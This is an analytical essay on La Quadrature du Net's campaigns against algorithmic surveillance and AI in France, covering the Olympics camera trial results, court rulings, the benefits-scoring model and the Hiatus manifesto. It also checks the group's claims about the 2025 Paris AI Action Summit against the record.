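# La Quadrature du Net's critique of the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

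## La Quadrature du Net and algorithmic surveillance in France before the summit

La Quadrature du Net is a French association that campaigns and litigates on digital rights. Internet and free-software activists founded it in 2008. According to its *2024 Activity Report*, the group ended that year with 17 members and 11 employees. Donations of €310,000 made up 60% of its income, and private foundations, including the Open Society Foundations, supplied another 38%. Much of the work consists of filing freedom-of-information requests, reading public contracts and publishing the findings. The group then takes some of the cases to court, and it writes technical notes for legislators. A thread on its forum, *Briefcam à Moirans (38)*, describes one case. A resident of Moirans, a small town near Grenoble, was astonished to find the town's name in a report by a video-surveillance trade association.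 He asked the town hall for its camera contracts and got a very incomplete answer. In 2021 the group took the town to court.

In February 2025, the group attacked the Paris AI Action Summit, an international meeting that France hosted at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February. President Emmanuel Macron chaired it with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Britain had hosted the first summit in the series, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where talks centred on the severe risks that the most advanced models might pose. The Seoul summit in May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. The French organisers replaced "safety" in the original title with "action" and widened the programme to jobs, culture, public-interest AI and international governance.

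La Quadrature du Net had formed its view of AI largely through its work on surveillance in French towns. Its Technopolice campaign had been documenting police surveillance technology there since 2019, above all algorithmic video surveillance ("VSA" in French), software that automatically analyses camera images to flag chosen events, objects or behaviour. The group did not set up a working group on AI in general until autumn 2023, and it launched Hiatus, a coalition against the mass deployment of AI, in the same month as the summit.

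### From camera to alert

France's human-rights commission, the CNCDH, defines algorithmic surveillance in its *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024) as the use of software to analyse surveillance camera images and detect, in real time, events that may put public safety at risk.

A camera, usually a fixed one, sends video to a server, where software picks out people, vehicles and objects. The supplier has trained this software on many short clips, each labelled to show whether it contains, for example, a fall. Whoever runs the system draws a zone on the camera's picture, such as a polygon along a railway track, and sets a condition for an alert, such as more than a certain number of people per square metre. When the images meet that condition, the server records the camera, the time and the type of event, and an alert appears on a screen. A human operator looks at the images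 and decides whether to send anyone.

*Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the Comité d'évaluation's official evaluation of the French trial, describes how software for detecting abandoned bags can fail in a station. If the software is set to raise an alert once a bag has stood alone for a minute, it raises a false one when the owner is just outside the frame. It does the same when it fails to detect an owner in the frame, because he is sitting down or his coat is close in colour to the floor. The opposite error is harder to notice. If a stranger stops next to a bag that really has been abandoned, the software raises no alert because it cannot tell one person from another. The committee also found that the software mistook benches, bins and puddles for abandoned objects and, more seriously, people who were sitting still, particularly homeless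 people. The alert did not mark the part of the picture that had triggered it, so the operator had to work that out.

In Technopolice's *Projet de loi relatif aux Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023), a briefing for members of parliament, the group argued that each step in this chain involves a political choice. People select the training clips, label them, and decide which conduct deserves an alert. They usually work for a private company, which ends up defining what is normal in a public place.

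### The Olympics law

Cities such as Nice and Marseille acquired systems of this kind before French law provided for them. The CNIL, France's data-protection authority, had held since 2022 that only a specific law could authorise such analysis on public streets. It repeated this position in 2024, giving the example that a town may not use its street cameras to detect fly-tipping unless a law allows it (CNIL, 2024).

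Parliament passed a law of that kind, for a narrow field, on 19 May 2023. Article 10 of the law on the Paris Olympics (article 7 in the bill) allowed algorithmic video surveillance as an experiment until 31 March 2025. Its only permitted purpose was the security of sporting, recreational or cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or to serious threats to people's safety. It covered the venues, their surroundings and the public transport that served them. A decree then fixed the eight events that the software could look for:

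- abandoned objects;
- the presence or use of weapons;
- a person or vehicle moving in the wrong direction;
- entry into a forbidden or sensitive area;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- crowd movements;
- excessive crowd density;
- fires.

The law banned facial recognition, any other use of biometric data, and any link with other files of personal data. An alert could not by itself justify a decision about an individual or a prosecution. Each deployment needed an authorisation of at most a month from the prefect, the state's local representative, and the public usually had a right to advance notice. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the article, on the understanding that a prefect must end an authorisation as soon as the grounds for it no longer apply.

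### What the trial found

In 2024, about 800 cameras ran the software, at some 70 sites and around thirty events. The Paris police, the national rail company SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP used a product from Wintics, while the town of Cannes used one from Videtics. Parliamentarians and independent experts sat on the Comité d'évaluation alongside the police and the transport companies. The software's users supplied the statistics.

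| Event | User and period | Correct alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,222 | 324 |
| Entry into a forbidden area | SNCF, 56 days of the trial | 660 | 233 |
| Excessive density | RATP, Olympics | 305 | 41 |
| Excessive density | Paris police, Paralympics | 359 | 42 |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 |
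| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics | 42 | 151 |
| Abandoned objects | SNCF, 56 days of the trial | 206 | 423 |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 4 | 3 |

The committee rated the software broadly satisfactory for intrusions, wrong-way movement and density, though users had often set the density threshold so high that few alerts of any kind could occur. It was inconsistent on crowd movements, listing them among the satisfactory uses in one passage and calling the results uncertain in the next, perhaps because there were only a handful of detections.

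The software was poor at detecting abandoned objects, and its results were worse than the table suggests. Of SNCF's 270 alerts for objects during the Olympics, 168 were false, 94 of them because of station furniture. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 concerned cleaning equipment, and SNCF considered the other 21 relevant. The committee judged performance on fires and falls very poor. The software reacted to car headlights and illuminated signs, and in Cannes it registered a pavement as a person on the ground.

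Only Cannes tested firearm detection. At the film festival, an outstretched arm or someone scratching their nose could set off an alert, while the software missed some of the guns police officers wore close to the body. Results improved at the Christmas market, where the cameras were better placed. The software detected soldiers' weapons there, and officers who went to check one alert in person found a blunt katana won at a funfair stall.

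The table covers little besides false alarms because users rarely measured missed events, which would have required someone to watch the same feeds in parallel. SNCF also stated that over 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, but this conflicts with its own totals unless the definitions changed during the trial. With 168 false alerts for objects alone, that rate leaves room for about 30 false intrusion alerts during the Games. Only about 180 intrusion alerts fell outside the Games, so even if all of them were false, the trial's total would be about 210, fewer than the 233 SNCF counted.

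Even correct alerts seldom led to action. RATP counted 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics and passed 14 to its security control room. The Paris police attributed one intervention to the software, and SNCF attributed four across the two Games. At the Cannes film festival, the system produced 37,194 alarms, none of which required an officer on the ground. The committee attributes the low numbers during the Games to the heavy police presence in Paris, since officers would have noticed most incidents anyway. That seems fair, and the software was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, a large uninhabited site with few patrols. But this explanation weakens Parliament's justification for the experiment, which was the security needs of the Games.

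On civil liberties, the committee found no breach of the constitution, EU law or the 2023 law's substantive limits, but it faulted the Paris police for publishing one authorisation five days after signing it, when the cameras were already running. The group had told the committee that a person's silhouette might count as biometric data, in which case the software would violate the law's own ban. The committee disagreed "at this stage" but acknowledged that the point was disputed.

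### An experiment, or a first step

The group's main objection was that legal algorithmic surveillance would last and spread, which better software would not have prevented. In its January 2023 briefing, Technopolice predicted that the technology, once legal, would not disappear after 2025. The precedents it cited were the intelligence services' "black boxes", a surveillance measure that began as an experiment and became permanent, and state-of-emergency powers that later passed into ordinary law. On this argument, the festive, exceptional setting of the Olympics lets a government pass measures it could not pass in normal times. Japan's government, for instance, used the approaching Tokyo Games to pass an anti-conspiracy law after three failed attempts. When the group met members of the evaluation committee in June 2024, it called the Games a pretext and warned that each use people get accustomed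 to makes the next easier to introduce, up to facial and emotion recognition.

One argument for the experiment is that SNCF has around 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, so software that points an operator to the right screen could help while leaving decisions to people. Disorder at the Champions League final in May 2022 had also led the government's delegate for major sporting events and Senate committees to recommend a legal framework. Officials wanted the French security industry to have an "ethical" product to offer, and they could point to the experiment's safeguards: a closed list of events, no biometrics, an end date, and an outside evaluation. These rules were clearly stricter than the earlier practice of towns simply buying the software.

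The users' later requests support the group's case, though. The Comité d'évaluation recorded that RATP wanted standing authorisations, the detection of fights and the tracking of individuals by non-biometric means. SNCF's video operators saw a use for automatic real-time searches for people. The Paris police prefect told deputies in September 2024 that he would push for renewal, and the government's delegation for the Games wanted to extend the law to everyday security, while still ruling out facial recognition. These requests don't prove that anyone had planned an expansion from the start. But article 10 had deliberately excluded several of these uses, and the requests came from bodies whose own trial had led to a handful of interventions.

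In a survey of 1,005 people for the committee, 81% favoured AI cameras that spot risky situations without identifying anyone, although 62% thought AI would make general surveillance commonplace.

The committee left politicians to decide whether to end or extend the trial. Senators Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) reviewed the same trial in *Rapport d'information*, a few days after the summit. According to the Sénat's summary, they found the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and found several arguments for prolonging the trial. This is a reasonable reading of the data, but it also allows a temporary measure to continue despite weak results, because limited evidence becomes a reason to collect more.

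### Orléans and Moirans

Article 10 covered only events exposed to security risks, so systems that towns ran on their own remained open to legal challenge. For some time, judges avoided deciding whether such systems were lawful. In Marseille, the administrative court rejected La Quadrature du Net's case against the city's system in June 2023, and the appeal court annulled that judgment in October 2024. The Comité d'évaluation noted that neither court settled the software's legality.

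The group's first clear win was against a system of microphones in Orléans, which the city had installed with sound-analysis software to work alongside its surveillance cameras. The group sued in December 2021. In September 2023 the CNIL declared the combination of algorithmic listening and video surveillance illegal. According to La Quadrature du Net, the Orléans administrative court held the system unlawful in summer 2024 and annulled the agreement the city had signed for it.

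The Moirans case was about BriefCam, a program that mostly works on recorded footage. Investigators can use it to find or follow people by clothing, gender, general appearance or, with facial recognition switched on, face. Whether such searches differ from live alerts became contentious. La Quadrature du Net had argued since 2023 that the distinction has no technical basis, because the same kind of algorithm picks out a "suspect" in an archive and a "suspicious event" on a live feed. French law does distinguish the two, and allows the police to use such software in criminal investigations under judicial authority.

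Four days before a hearing set for early December 2024, the CNIL filed observations accepting after-the-fact use under certain conditions, and the court postponed the hearing to 20 December. In its reply, La Quadrature du Net (2025) accused the authority of multiple errors of law and argued that a town has no powers of criminal investigation. The Tribunal administratif de Grenoble (2025) ruled on 24 January 2025, about two weeks before the summit. It ordered the town to stop using the software immediately, as La Quadrature du Net announced in *Justice finally finds Briefcam unlawful*. Kurrant's *French Court Bans AI Surveillance Software, Setting Precedent*, a trade-press report that gets the date of the ruling wrong, says the court found that the software processed personal data without a clear purpose or privacy safeguards. If that is accurate, the ruling condemned Moirans's use of BriefCam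 and did not affect the events covered by article 10.

La Quadrature du Net also complained to the CNIL in 2024 about Prevent PCP, a European project to detect abandoned luggage in large stations by identifying and tracking its owners. It called the deployments, at the Gare du Nord and elsewhere, completely illegal. The Comité d'évaluation, however, reported that SNCF and RATP cancelled the operational tests planned for 2024 because the new law did not allow searches for people by clothing or build.

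### The family-benefits score

Besides cameras, La Quadrature du Net also criticises the software that French public bodies use to score and check people. The main target of this campaign, called France Contrôle, is the CNAF, the national family-benefits fund. The fund's model gives each household on benefits a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the risk that its file contains an overpayment. The model uses data the fund already holds about income, work, housing and family situation. A high score makes a check more likely, and a check can involve a home visit and a request for bank statements.

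The group obtained the source code of older versions of the model and reported that a low income, unemployment, a high rent relative to income, and working while receiving a disability allowance all raise the score. It argues that the fund therefore directs its most intrusive checks at the people with the least money, and that this discriminates directly against disabled people and indirectly against single parents, most of whom are women. The fund responds that it uses the model to find errors in files, most of them honest mistakes, and that a human agent carries out the check and decides what follows.

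Both descriptions could be true. Benefits that depend on income require frequent declarations, which produce mistakes, so a model that predicts mistakes well will select poor households more often than others. The dispute is therefore less about the model's accuracy than about whether accuracy can justify checking poor households more often.

In October 2024 the group and 14 other organisations, including Amnesty International France and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took the matter to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. When La Quadrature du Net wrote its review of the year, the fund and the health ministry had both filed their defence and the case was still pending.

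## The campaign against AI and the Hiatus manifesto

After years of contesting particular systems, such as street cameras and the family-benefits score, La Quadrature du Net turned against AI as such in late 2024. It had announced the plan in a fundraising appeal before the Olympic camera trials began, complaining that AI was spreading rapidly and that nobody had organised resistance. The association discussed its AI working group's programme in April 2024, then debated a common position. It built its next fundraising campaign, launched at the end of November 2024, around that position. La Quadrature du Net's *It's not AI, it's state-of-the-art exploitation*, which appears to date from that launch, sets out the argument and ends with a request for donations.

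### Data, capital and resources

The group attributes the boom in generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) to a triple accumulation. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent years collecting data on people to predict their behaviour. They can now also index vast amounts of text, sound and images from the web, which the group regards as a common good that these companies have appropriated. Financial markets, helped by accommodating governments, supplied the capital needed to process all this. The companies spend it on graphics chips, undersea cables and data centres, which require metals, rare earths, water and electricity.

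In this view, AI results from existing problems in the digital economy and makes them worse. Correcting a biased model would therefore leave most of the harm, because the same few companies would still hold the data and the money.

The triple accumulation account fits the makers of large general-purpose models well but fits the family-benefits score much less well, though the group treats both as AI. A public body built the scoring model from records it already held, without needing to index the web or attract investors.

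### Cancer detection and the lost little girl

The group argues that promoters of AI keep returning to one appealing example, software that reads medical images better than a human eye and finds cancers earlier than a doctor. It calls such uses an isolated heroic moment that conceals a different political agenda. The group had encountered the same rhetorical device in its work on surveillance. Governments had cited child pornography and terrorism for over twenty years to justify monitoring communications, and advocates of police cameras told a story about a little girl lost in the city whom facial recognition finds within minutes.

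La Quadrature du Net's *Algorithmic Video Surveillance* (2025), the English version of a 2024 brochure, gives the reasoning in more detail. Companies emphasise uses such as counting cars, spotting rubbish on pavements or finding abandoned luggage. However, the software must continuously scan everything in the camera's view, including people, to find a suitcase. The group adds that the same algorithms detect an object in the road and a person sleeping on the street. It concludes that no technical boundary can separate acceptable from unacceptable uses, and that only a total ban would protect the public. It also distrusts laws that prohibit only facial recognition, because banning one technique makes the permitted ones look harmless.

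This reasoning only partly applies to medicine. Finding the lost girl by facial recognition means analysing the faces of everyone who passes the cameras, so the good use involves the bad one. Mammogram software analyses images of women who came to be screened, and a hospital can use it without anyone scoring benefit claimants. Success in the hospital may well make it easier to win money and goodwill for AI elsewhere, but that political connection is no reason to restrict the hospital's software.

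The group also claimed that medical tools of this kind were still in development and would only supplement doctors' knowledge. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Counting these cancers requires following women long after screening, so radiologists were almost certainly using the software on Swedish mammograms before the group wrote its text.

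Interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, which is more than a supplement to their knowledge, although radiologists remained in charge and a trial could be called the last stage of development. The group had protected its main argument by saying that it held regardless of how effective the tools were. Still, the heroic example is real, and critics of AI now have to concede it and argue about other uses.

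### The coalition and its signatories

La Quadrature du Net used the coming summit to look for allies. According to its *2025 Activity Report* (2026), it drafted a manifesto, circulated it among its networks and invited organisations that agreed with it to join a coalition for a "systemic critique" of AI, covering the industry and the policies behind it as well as individual products. Le Monde published the text with ten signatures as an op-ed dated 6 February, *L'intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* (2025). The group published it on its own site the next day, three days before the summit opened, as *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World*.

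The full version, Hiatus' *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux*, lists 22 first signatories, each from a different organisation. Raquel Radaut, a spokesperson, signed for La Quadrature du Net. The others included:

- the trade union federation Solidaires and the secondary teachers' union SNES-FSU;
- the Syndicat de la magistrature and the Syndicat des avocats de France, which represent magistrates and lawyers;
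- the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human-rights association, and Sherpa, which brings legal cases over corporate abuses;
- Attac, which campaigns against the power of finance, and the environmental groups Agir pour l'environnement and Scientifiques en rébellion;
- Framasoft, a free-software association, and L'Atelier Paysan, a cooperative that helps farmers build their own machinery.

No organisation of doctors or patients appears on the list.

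Much of the manifesto's wording comes from La Quadrature du Net's late-2024 text, including the reference to the accumulation of data, capital and resources and, almost word for word, the passage on Europe's place in the AI race. The manifesto therefore shows how much support the group's analysis had, but it is only weak evidence that 22 organisations reached the same conclusions independently.

### The charges

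Most of the charges are rhetorical questions, without figures or references. That is normal for an op-ed, but it means the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

The signatories say AI intensifies the exploitation of the people who develop and maintain its infrastructure, particularly in the global South, where they see it prolonging neo-colonial relations. They also say it takes skills and control over tools away from workers in fields from farming to the arts, and gives managers more power. A few months earlier, La Quadrature du Net had written more specifically about hundreds of thousands of "data workers" who refine models and check their output, and had predicted wage cuts and the massive destruction of skilled jobs. It granted that AI saves some office workers time, but predicted that employers would respond by speeding up the work. The coalition's text leaves out the forecasts about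 wages and job losses, which makes it easier to defend, because deskilling and tighter supervision can happen without any fall in employment.

The charge of discrimination by gender, class and race has stronger support in France because of the litigation over the family-benefits score. LDH's *Les dangers d'une IA invasive* (2025) argues that AI ought to give a better picture of economic and social conditions, but in practice is used heavily to monitor poor people. Still, one disputed scoring model, even a very large one, cannot establish the signatories' claim that organisations "most often" impose AI without real regard for its effects on human rights.

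They also describe AI in public services as working in symbiosis with austerity. They seem to mean that budget cuts create demand for automation, which then makes further cuts easier. In late 2024, the group gave the example of a teaching tool from a start-up founded by a former Microsoft executive, which French schools had been testing since September without prior evaluation. The complaint about haste is reasonable, but the example does not show whether the tool replaced any spending on teachers.

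The ecological charge follows from the account of accumulation, because more powerful chips and more data centres require more mining, water and energy. Few people would dispute that. The signatories also say that AI is accelerating ecological disaster. That claim depends on how large AI's share of the damage is, and they give no figures for it. La Quadrature had, however, done fieldwork on data centres in Marseille in 2024 and helped to found a local collective on the subject, Le Nuage était sous nos pieds ("the cloud was under our feet"), which also signed the manifesto.

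The manifesto's signatories dismiss the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, as a law that first and foremost promotes a booming market. La Quadrature du Net had gone further in an earlier text, accusing the Act of seeking to deregulate that market. The Act's first article lists improving the internal market and encouraging the uptake of trustworthy AI among its purposes, but also protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Act prohibits some practices outright. The claim that market promotion comes first is therefore a judgement, and the manifesto does not support it with any analysis of the Act's provisions. La Quadrature du Net acknowledged that it had not followed the legislation in detail in 2024, although it published two articles on it.

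### A race already lost?

The signatories object most sharply to the argument that Europe must spend public money on AI to keep up with the United States and China. La Quadrature du Net had found this argument in reports by a French government committee on generative AI and by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. It complained that governments found "magic money" for technology while subjecting public services to austerity. The coalition calls such policies absurd because, according to its French text, everything suggests that Europe cannot close the gap and the race is lost in advance. In the English translation, which is less firm, catching up "seems unlikely" and the race is "probably" lost.

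Events up to the end of 2026 are consistent with the cautious version. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made the strongest public models. The best models that anyone can download were Chinese.

The gap may not be permanent. China's place in the field shows that developers outside the United States can compete, though Europe would need comparable money and computing power. Another reason to fund European models, even if they never lead, is to depend less on American suppliers. The signatories themselves complain that AI makes public administrations more technologically dependent, though their answer would presumably be to use less of it. That position is coherent, but it rests on their view that AI does harm and would stand even if Europe were ahead. They make harm their main objection when they call the policies absurd but, "more importantly", dangerous.

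### Two demands and a reservation

The manifesto ends with demands for democratic control over AI and drastic limits on its uses, so that human, social and environmental rights take precedence. The signatories do not say which uses should stop, who would decide, or how. They promised joint actions over the following months to turn the text into policy.

The coalition also did not want to prejudge certain specific applications that might serve the general interest. This reservation takes up only half a sentence, and heise's *France*, a German press report on the launch, omits it and describes resistance to AI in general. But it separates the coalition's position on AI from La Quadrature's position on algorithmic video surveillance, which allows no exceptions. A mammography programme, for example, could continue under a drastic limitation of AI. The reservation also makes the missing procedure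 more important, because promoters would all claim that their applications qualify, and someone would have to decide which ones do.

### Bortzmeyer's objection

On 9 February 2025 the French internet engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2025), who generally agrees with the organisations that signed the manifesto, argued in *Faut-il critiquer l'IA ?* that it was misdirected because it gave AI too large a role. He wrote that companies and governments impose most digital technology, and most technical innovation in general, without much thought for human rights. On austerity, he argued that French governments had been damaging public services in the name of going paperless long before ChatGPT, and pointed to a report by the Défenseure des droits, France's rights ombudsman, on the online system for residence permits.

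Bortzmeyer thinks the manifesto gives the impression that things were going more or less well until AI caused a break. Paradoxically, AI's most enthusiastic promoters believe this too. He accepts that language models exist and that text and image generators have improved greatly. But he regards "AI" as mainly a marketing term with no precise definition, and doubts that the new tools fundamentally change the questions people were already asking about computing.

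This reading of the manifesto is partly unfair. The manifesto opens by presenting the promises about AI as a continuation of half a century of rhetoric about computerisation. It mostly uses verbs that imply the harms already existed, saying that AI "intensifies" exploitation, "amplifies" deskilling and "prolongs" neo-colonial dynamics. The group's late-2024 text is more explicit, describing AI as an acceleration of computerisation and a consequence of existing problems. The clearest exception concerns health and education, where the signatories do claim novelty, warning of major consequences on which society has no hindsight at all.

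The objection is a bigger problem for the proposed remedy. If AI continues what computing was already doing, the signatories need to explain why they would limit AI in particular. Their best answer is scale, because a large enough increase, above all in the use of chips, energy and water, can matter even if the technology is not new in kind. That justifies limiting the data centres behind large models, but not the family-benefits score, the group's best-documented case of harm, which needs little computing power and was in use for years before the current boom. A limit aimed at generative AI would not affect the score, while one broad enough to include it would also cover a good deal of ordinary statistical software. The manifesto does not define AI, so it is unclear which of these limits its signatories want.

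## What the group said about the summit, checked against the record

La Quadrature du Net published its verdict on the summit within days, in *AI Action Summit* (2025), a short article subtitled "Accelerating, whatever the cost". The subtitle plays on Macron's speech at the end of the first day, when he said that the French, as Europeans, wanted to accelerate and reduce the gap. The official text is *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). A few sentences later, Macron promised to go on defending copyright, human creativity and children, a promise the group did not mention. He was speaking largely to investors, and he left regulation and the public interest for the heads of state's meeting the next day. The group therefore judged the summit mostly by its pitch to investors. That is a partial view, but Macron encouraged it by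 telling the investors that they had to choose Europe and France for AI, and that this was "exactly what this summit is about".

### AI in public services

The group first complains that governments are pushing AI into health, education, the armed forces and France Travail, the public employment service. It attributes this purely to cost-cutting and predicts that AI will automate entire sections of the bureaucracy.

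The government did make the announcements. On 6 February, four days before the summit, Prime Minister François Bayrou presented a national plan, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025). It promised AI assistants for all state employees, starting with health, justice and education, and a tool for every ministry within 12 months. The armed forces' 260,000 staff had already had access to an assistant since late 2024, built on a model from Mistral AI, the leading French developer. France Travail had worked with Mistral on a chatbot for its advisers and on software that matches job seekers with employers.

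"Pure" cost-cutting is an exaggeration. The government did promise time savings, such as 10 to 20% on processing environmental files, but it also said that France Travail's advisers would spend the time they gained on job seekers and companies. The group's suspicion looks more plausible in light of a report the national audit court published nine months later. In *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Cour des comptes recommended favouring public-sector uses of AI that raise efficiency and combat tax and benefit fraud, and calculating how much they would help repair the public finances. Given the dispute over the family-benefits score, this is close to what the group fears.

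But the acceleration came slowly. The auditors found that the national AI strategy had set aside no money for public-sector AI since 2023, and they called the results very disappointing. One early assistant for staff at local public-service counters had serious weaknesses in the quality of its answers and in tracing its sources.

The government tried again in June 2026 with €655 million for AI, including a single chatbot for the whole civil service. TNW's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* reported that the government had given no date for the chatbot. A deputy's written question in the Assemblée nationale gives the date as the end of 2026. So the group was right about the government's intentions in 2025 but overestimated how fast the administration could act on them.

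La Quadrature du Net also objected that officials presented Mistral as the guarantee of French and European sovereignty although American investors own part of it, among them Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who support Donald Trump. How much this matters depends on the size of their stakes and their voting rights, which the group does not give. Where the models run may matter more, because a ministry could buy French software and still depend on an American company to run it. Benoît Tabaka of Google France told deputies on 5 February that Google and Microsoft distribute Mistral's models through their own infrastructure, though the models can also run in French data centres, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). The deputy who asked about the civil-service chatbot complained that the government had not disclosed where it would be hosted.

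### The billions, and the €400 million

The group contrasted what it called the most austere French budget in twenty-five years with the billions in public and private money flowing into AI. Its largest figure, €109 billion, is correct. Macron announced that amount in private investment, French and foreign, and the Cour des comptes later described it as money for the coming years, essentially for data and computing centres. Because these were pledges, little of the money can have been flowing in February 2025.

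The group put the United Arab Emirates' share at €50 billion, the top of the €30 billion to €50 billion range mentioned in the Assemblée nationale that month. Its other two figures were €20 billion from the Canadian fund Brookfield and €10 billion from Bpifrance, the public investment bank. Neither figure appears in Macron's speech, which has no breakdown by investor, or in Bayrou's plan. Bpifrance would invest the €10 billion in AI companies, hoping for a return.

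The article misreports a smaller sum, saying that Bayrou announced €400 million in subsidies for building 35 data centres. Bayrou's plan contains no such subsidy. The 35 are sites, covering some 1,200 hectares in total, that the government considered suitable for data centres and that the grid could supply from 2027. Nobody had promised to build on all of them. The plan does include €400 million, but for research and development aid under the phase of the AI strategy that began in 2022. That week's news also included the €400 million starting capital of Current AI, a new foundation for public-interest AI. The group may have mistaken one of these sums for a data-centre subsidy.

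Despite the group's mistake, the plan does list public support for data centres, in the form of cheaper electricity. Large centres can get a tax reduction of €10.50 per megawatt-hour, under conditions that include environmental performance. Heavy users with stable or off-peak demand can get a further €5.70 per megawatt-hour off the network charge. A one-gigawatt centre running at full power all year would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours. If it qualified for both reductions, it would save about €142 million a year, and its total savings would exceed the group's €400 million figure before the end of the third year.

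Direct public spending on AI was much smaller than the group's "billions" suggest. According to the Cour des comptes, the state budgeted €1.1 billion for its AI strategy over 2023–2025, a third less than first announced, and only 35% had been spent by mid-2025. The sums announced for the following phase were lower still. Austerity evidently affected the AI budget too. On 5 February, the left-wing deputy Sophia Chikirou pressed Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, on how France would carry out her proposals for public AI research after cutting €1.5 billion from the research budget, and Bouverot answered in general terms.

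### Deregulation

La Quadrature du Net accuses Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, of wanting to trim the AI Act. Its main evidence is a sentence it attributes to Macron, that regulating before innovating would cut Europe off from innovation. The group does not say where or when the quote comes from, and it is not in his speech on the evening of 10 February. He made a similar but milder point in that speech. He promised to simplify and said that France and Europe had to "synchronize with the rest of the world", but he did not mention the AI Act.

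Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, was more specific in March. She told deputies she would ensure that France applied the Act in a balanced way that favoured innovation, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025). She also defended the Act's basic design, which sorts uses of AI by risk. At that point the French government was offering companies lenient application of the law. This fell short of dismantling it, though sufficiently lenient application may have much the same effect.

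The group also quotes the American vice-president, JD Vance, who enjoyed the "deregulatory flavor" of the conversations in Paris. But the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's declaration. The American refusal would be odd if the summit had been as deregulatory as the article suggests. Laetitia Saint-Paul, who chaired the March hearing, attributed it to a wish to keep the lead in AI whatever the consequences. The group never mentions the declaration in its article, which is a real gap in an assessment of a diplomatic summit.

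### Data centres and local objections

The government's own plans confirm most of what the group said about data centres. Under Bayrou's plan, a bill to simplify business life would allow large data centres to become "projects of major national interest". This status speeds up changes to local planning rules, makes exemptions from species protection legally safer and guarantees a quick connection to the grid. The government also intended to remove data centres from the remit of the Commission nationale du débat public, which organises public debates on major projects. Legal challenges would be heard at one level of court instead of two, which the government expected to save 9 to 18 months.

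The group mentioned planning, environmental protection and the public-debate commission. It overlooked the change in the courts, which is surprising given how often it litigates.

Macron called his method the "Notre-Dame approach", after the rebuilding of the Paris cathedral, which meant deciding, streamlining the procedures, putting somebody in charge and delivering. Speed is not undemocratic in itself, and Parliament still had to vote on the bill. Macron also said that the state had worked hard with local authorities to find the land. In his foreword to the plan, Bayrou wrote that AI must not be a subject only for round tables of specialists. He promised "AI cafés" all over France where people could discuss it, with a target of reaching two million people by the end of 2027. But residents would have no right to a formal public debate about a data centre near their homes.

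The group also accuses the government of selling nuclear power as a "low carbon" asset while ignoring its dangers. The label is accurate. French electricity emitted about 21 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour in 2024, against an EU average of 292 in 2023. Macron added that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours in 2024, so investors could simply "plug, baby, plug". He was also right, at least about a first wave of data centres. The grid operator was already connecting data centres with a capacity of 5 gigawatts. Even if they ran at full capacity all year, which data centres rarely do, they would use about 44 terawatt-hours, or half of those exports.

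However, a national surplus does little for a district whose local network is full. The group gives the example of Marseille, where it says the growth of data centres has delayed electrifying the docks used by cruise ships. The ships keep their engines running, and the fumes drift into the Saint-Antoine district. At the February hearing, Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the foreign ministry, said that data centres concentrate in Marseille because it connects directly to sixteen undersea cables. Tabaka, whose company wants more data centres, acknowledged at the same hearing that energy and free space are not always in the same place.

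### "Humanist" AI and techno-fascism

The group said references to a "humanist" AI fooled nobody. It said European leaders claimed to offer an alternative while imitating China and the United States, and that this rivalry foreshadowed "techno-fascism".

The organisers did have an alternative, which Bouverot had described to deputies on 5 February. She wanted a third way between the Americans and the Chinese, based on open-source models that would be smaller, use less energy and serve specific purposes. The summit was meant to show concrete examples of AI in health, industry, climate and education, and to raise the profile of France and Europe in AI. She announced two initiatives, a foundation for public-interest AI and a coalition for sustainable AI.

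The foundation and the sustainability coalition were both created. The foundation, Current AI, started with €400 million to finance open data and tools; the chair of the hearing had spoken of €2.5 billion over five years. The coalition works with the United Nations and the EU and aims to encourage smaller models. The summit also led to plans for an observatory of AI's energy use under the International Energy Agency. The group's article mentions none of this, so a reader would not learn that the organisers had any programme for the public interest.

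Even so, €400 million is less than 0.4% of €109 billion. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google was backing Current AI, and that Google and OpenAI were helping to fund ROOST, another summit initiative, which develops open tools for AI safety. Some industry money in such projects is probably unavoidable, but it makes them a weak counterweight to the industry.

Bouverot's third way was also hard to reconcile with Macron's speech. She had told deputies that with open-source tools and specific applications, France did not need infinite computing power, although it needed more than it had. Five days later, Macron compared his €109 billion with recent American announcements and called it "at the right scale" for a country of France's size. The group therefore has a good case for its charge of imitation.

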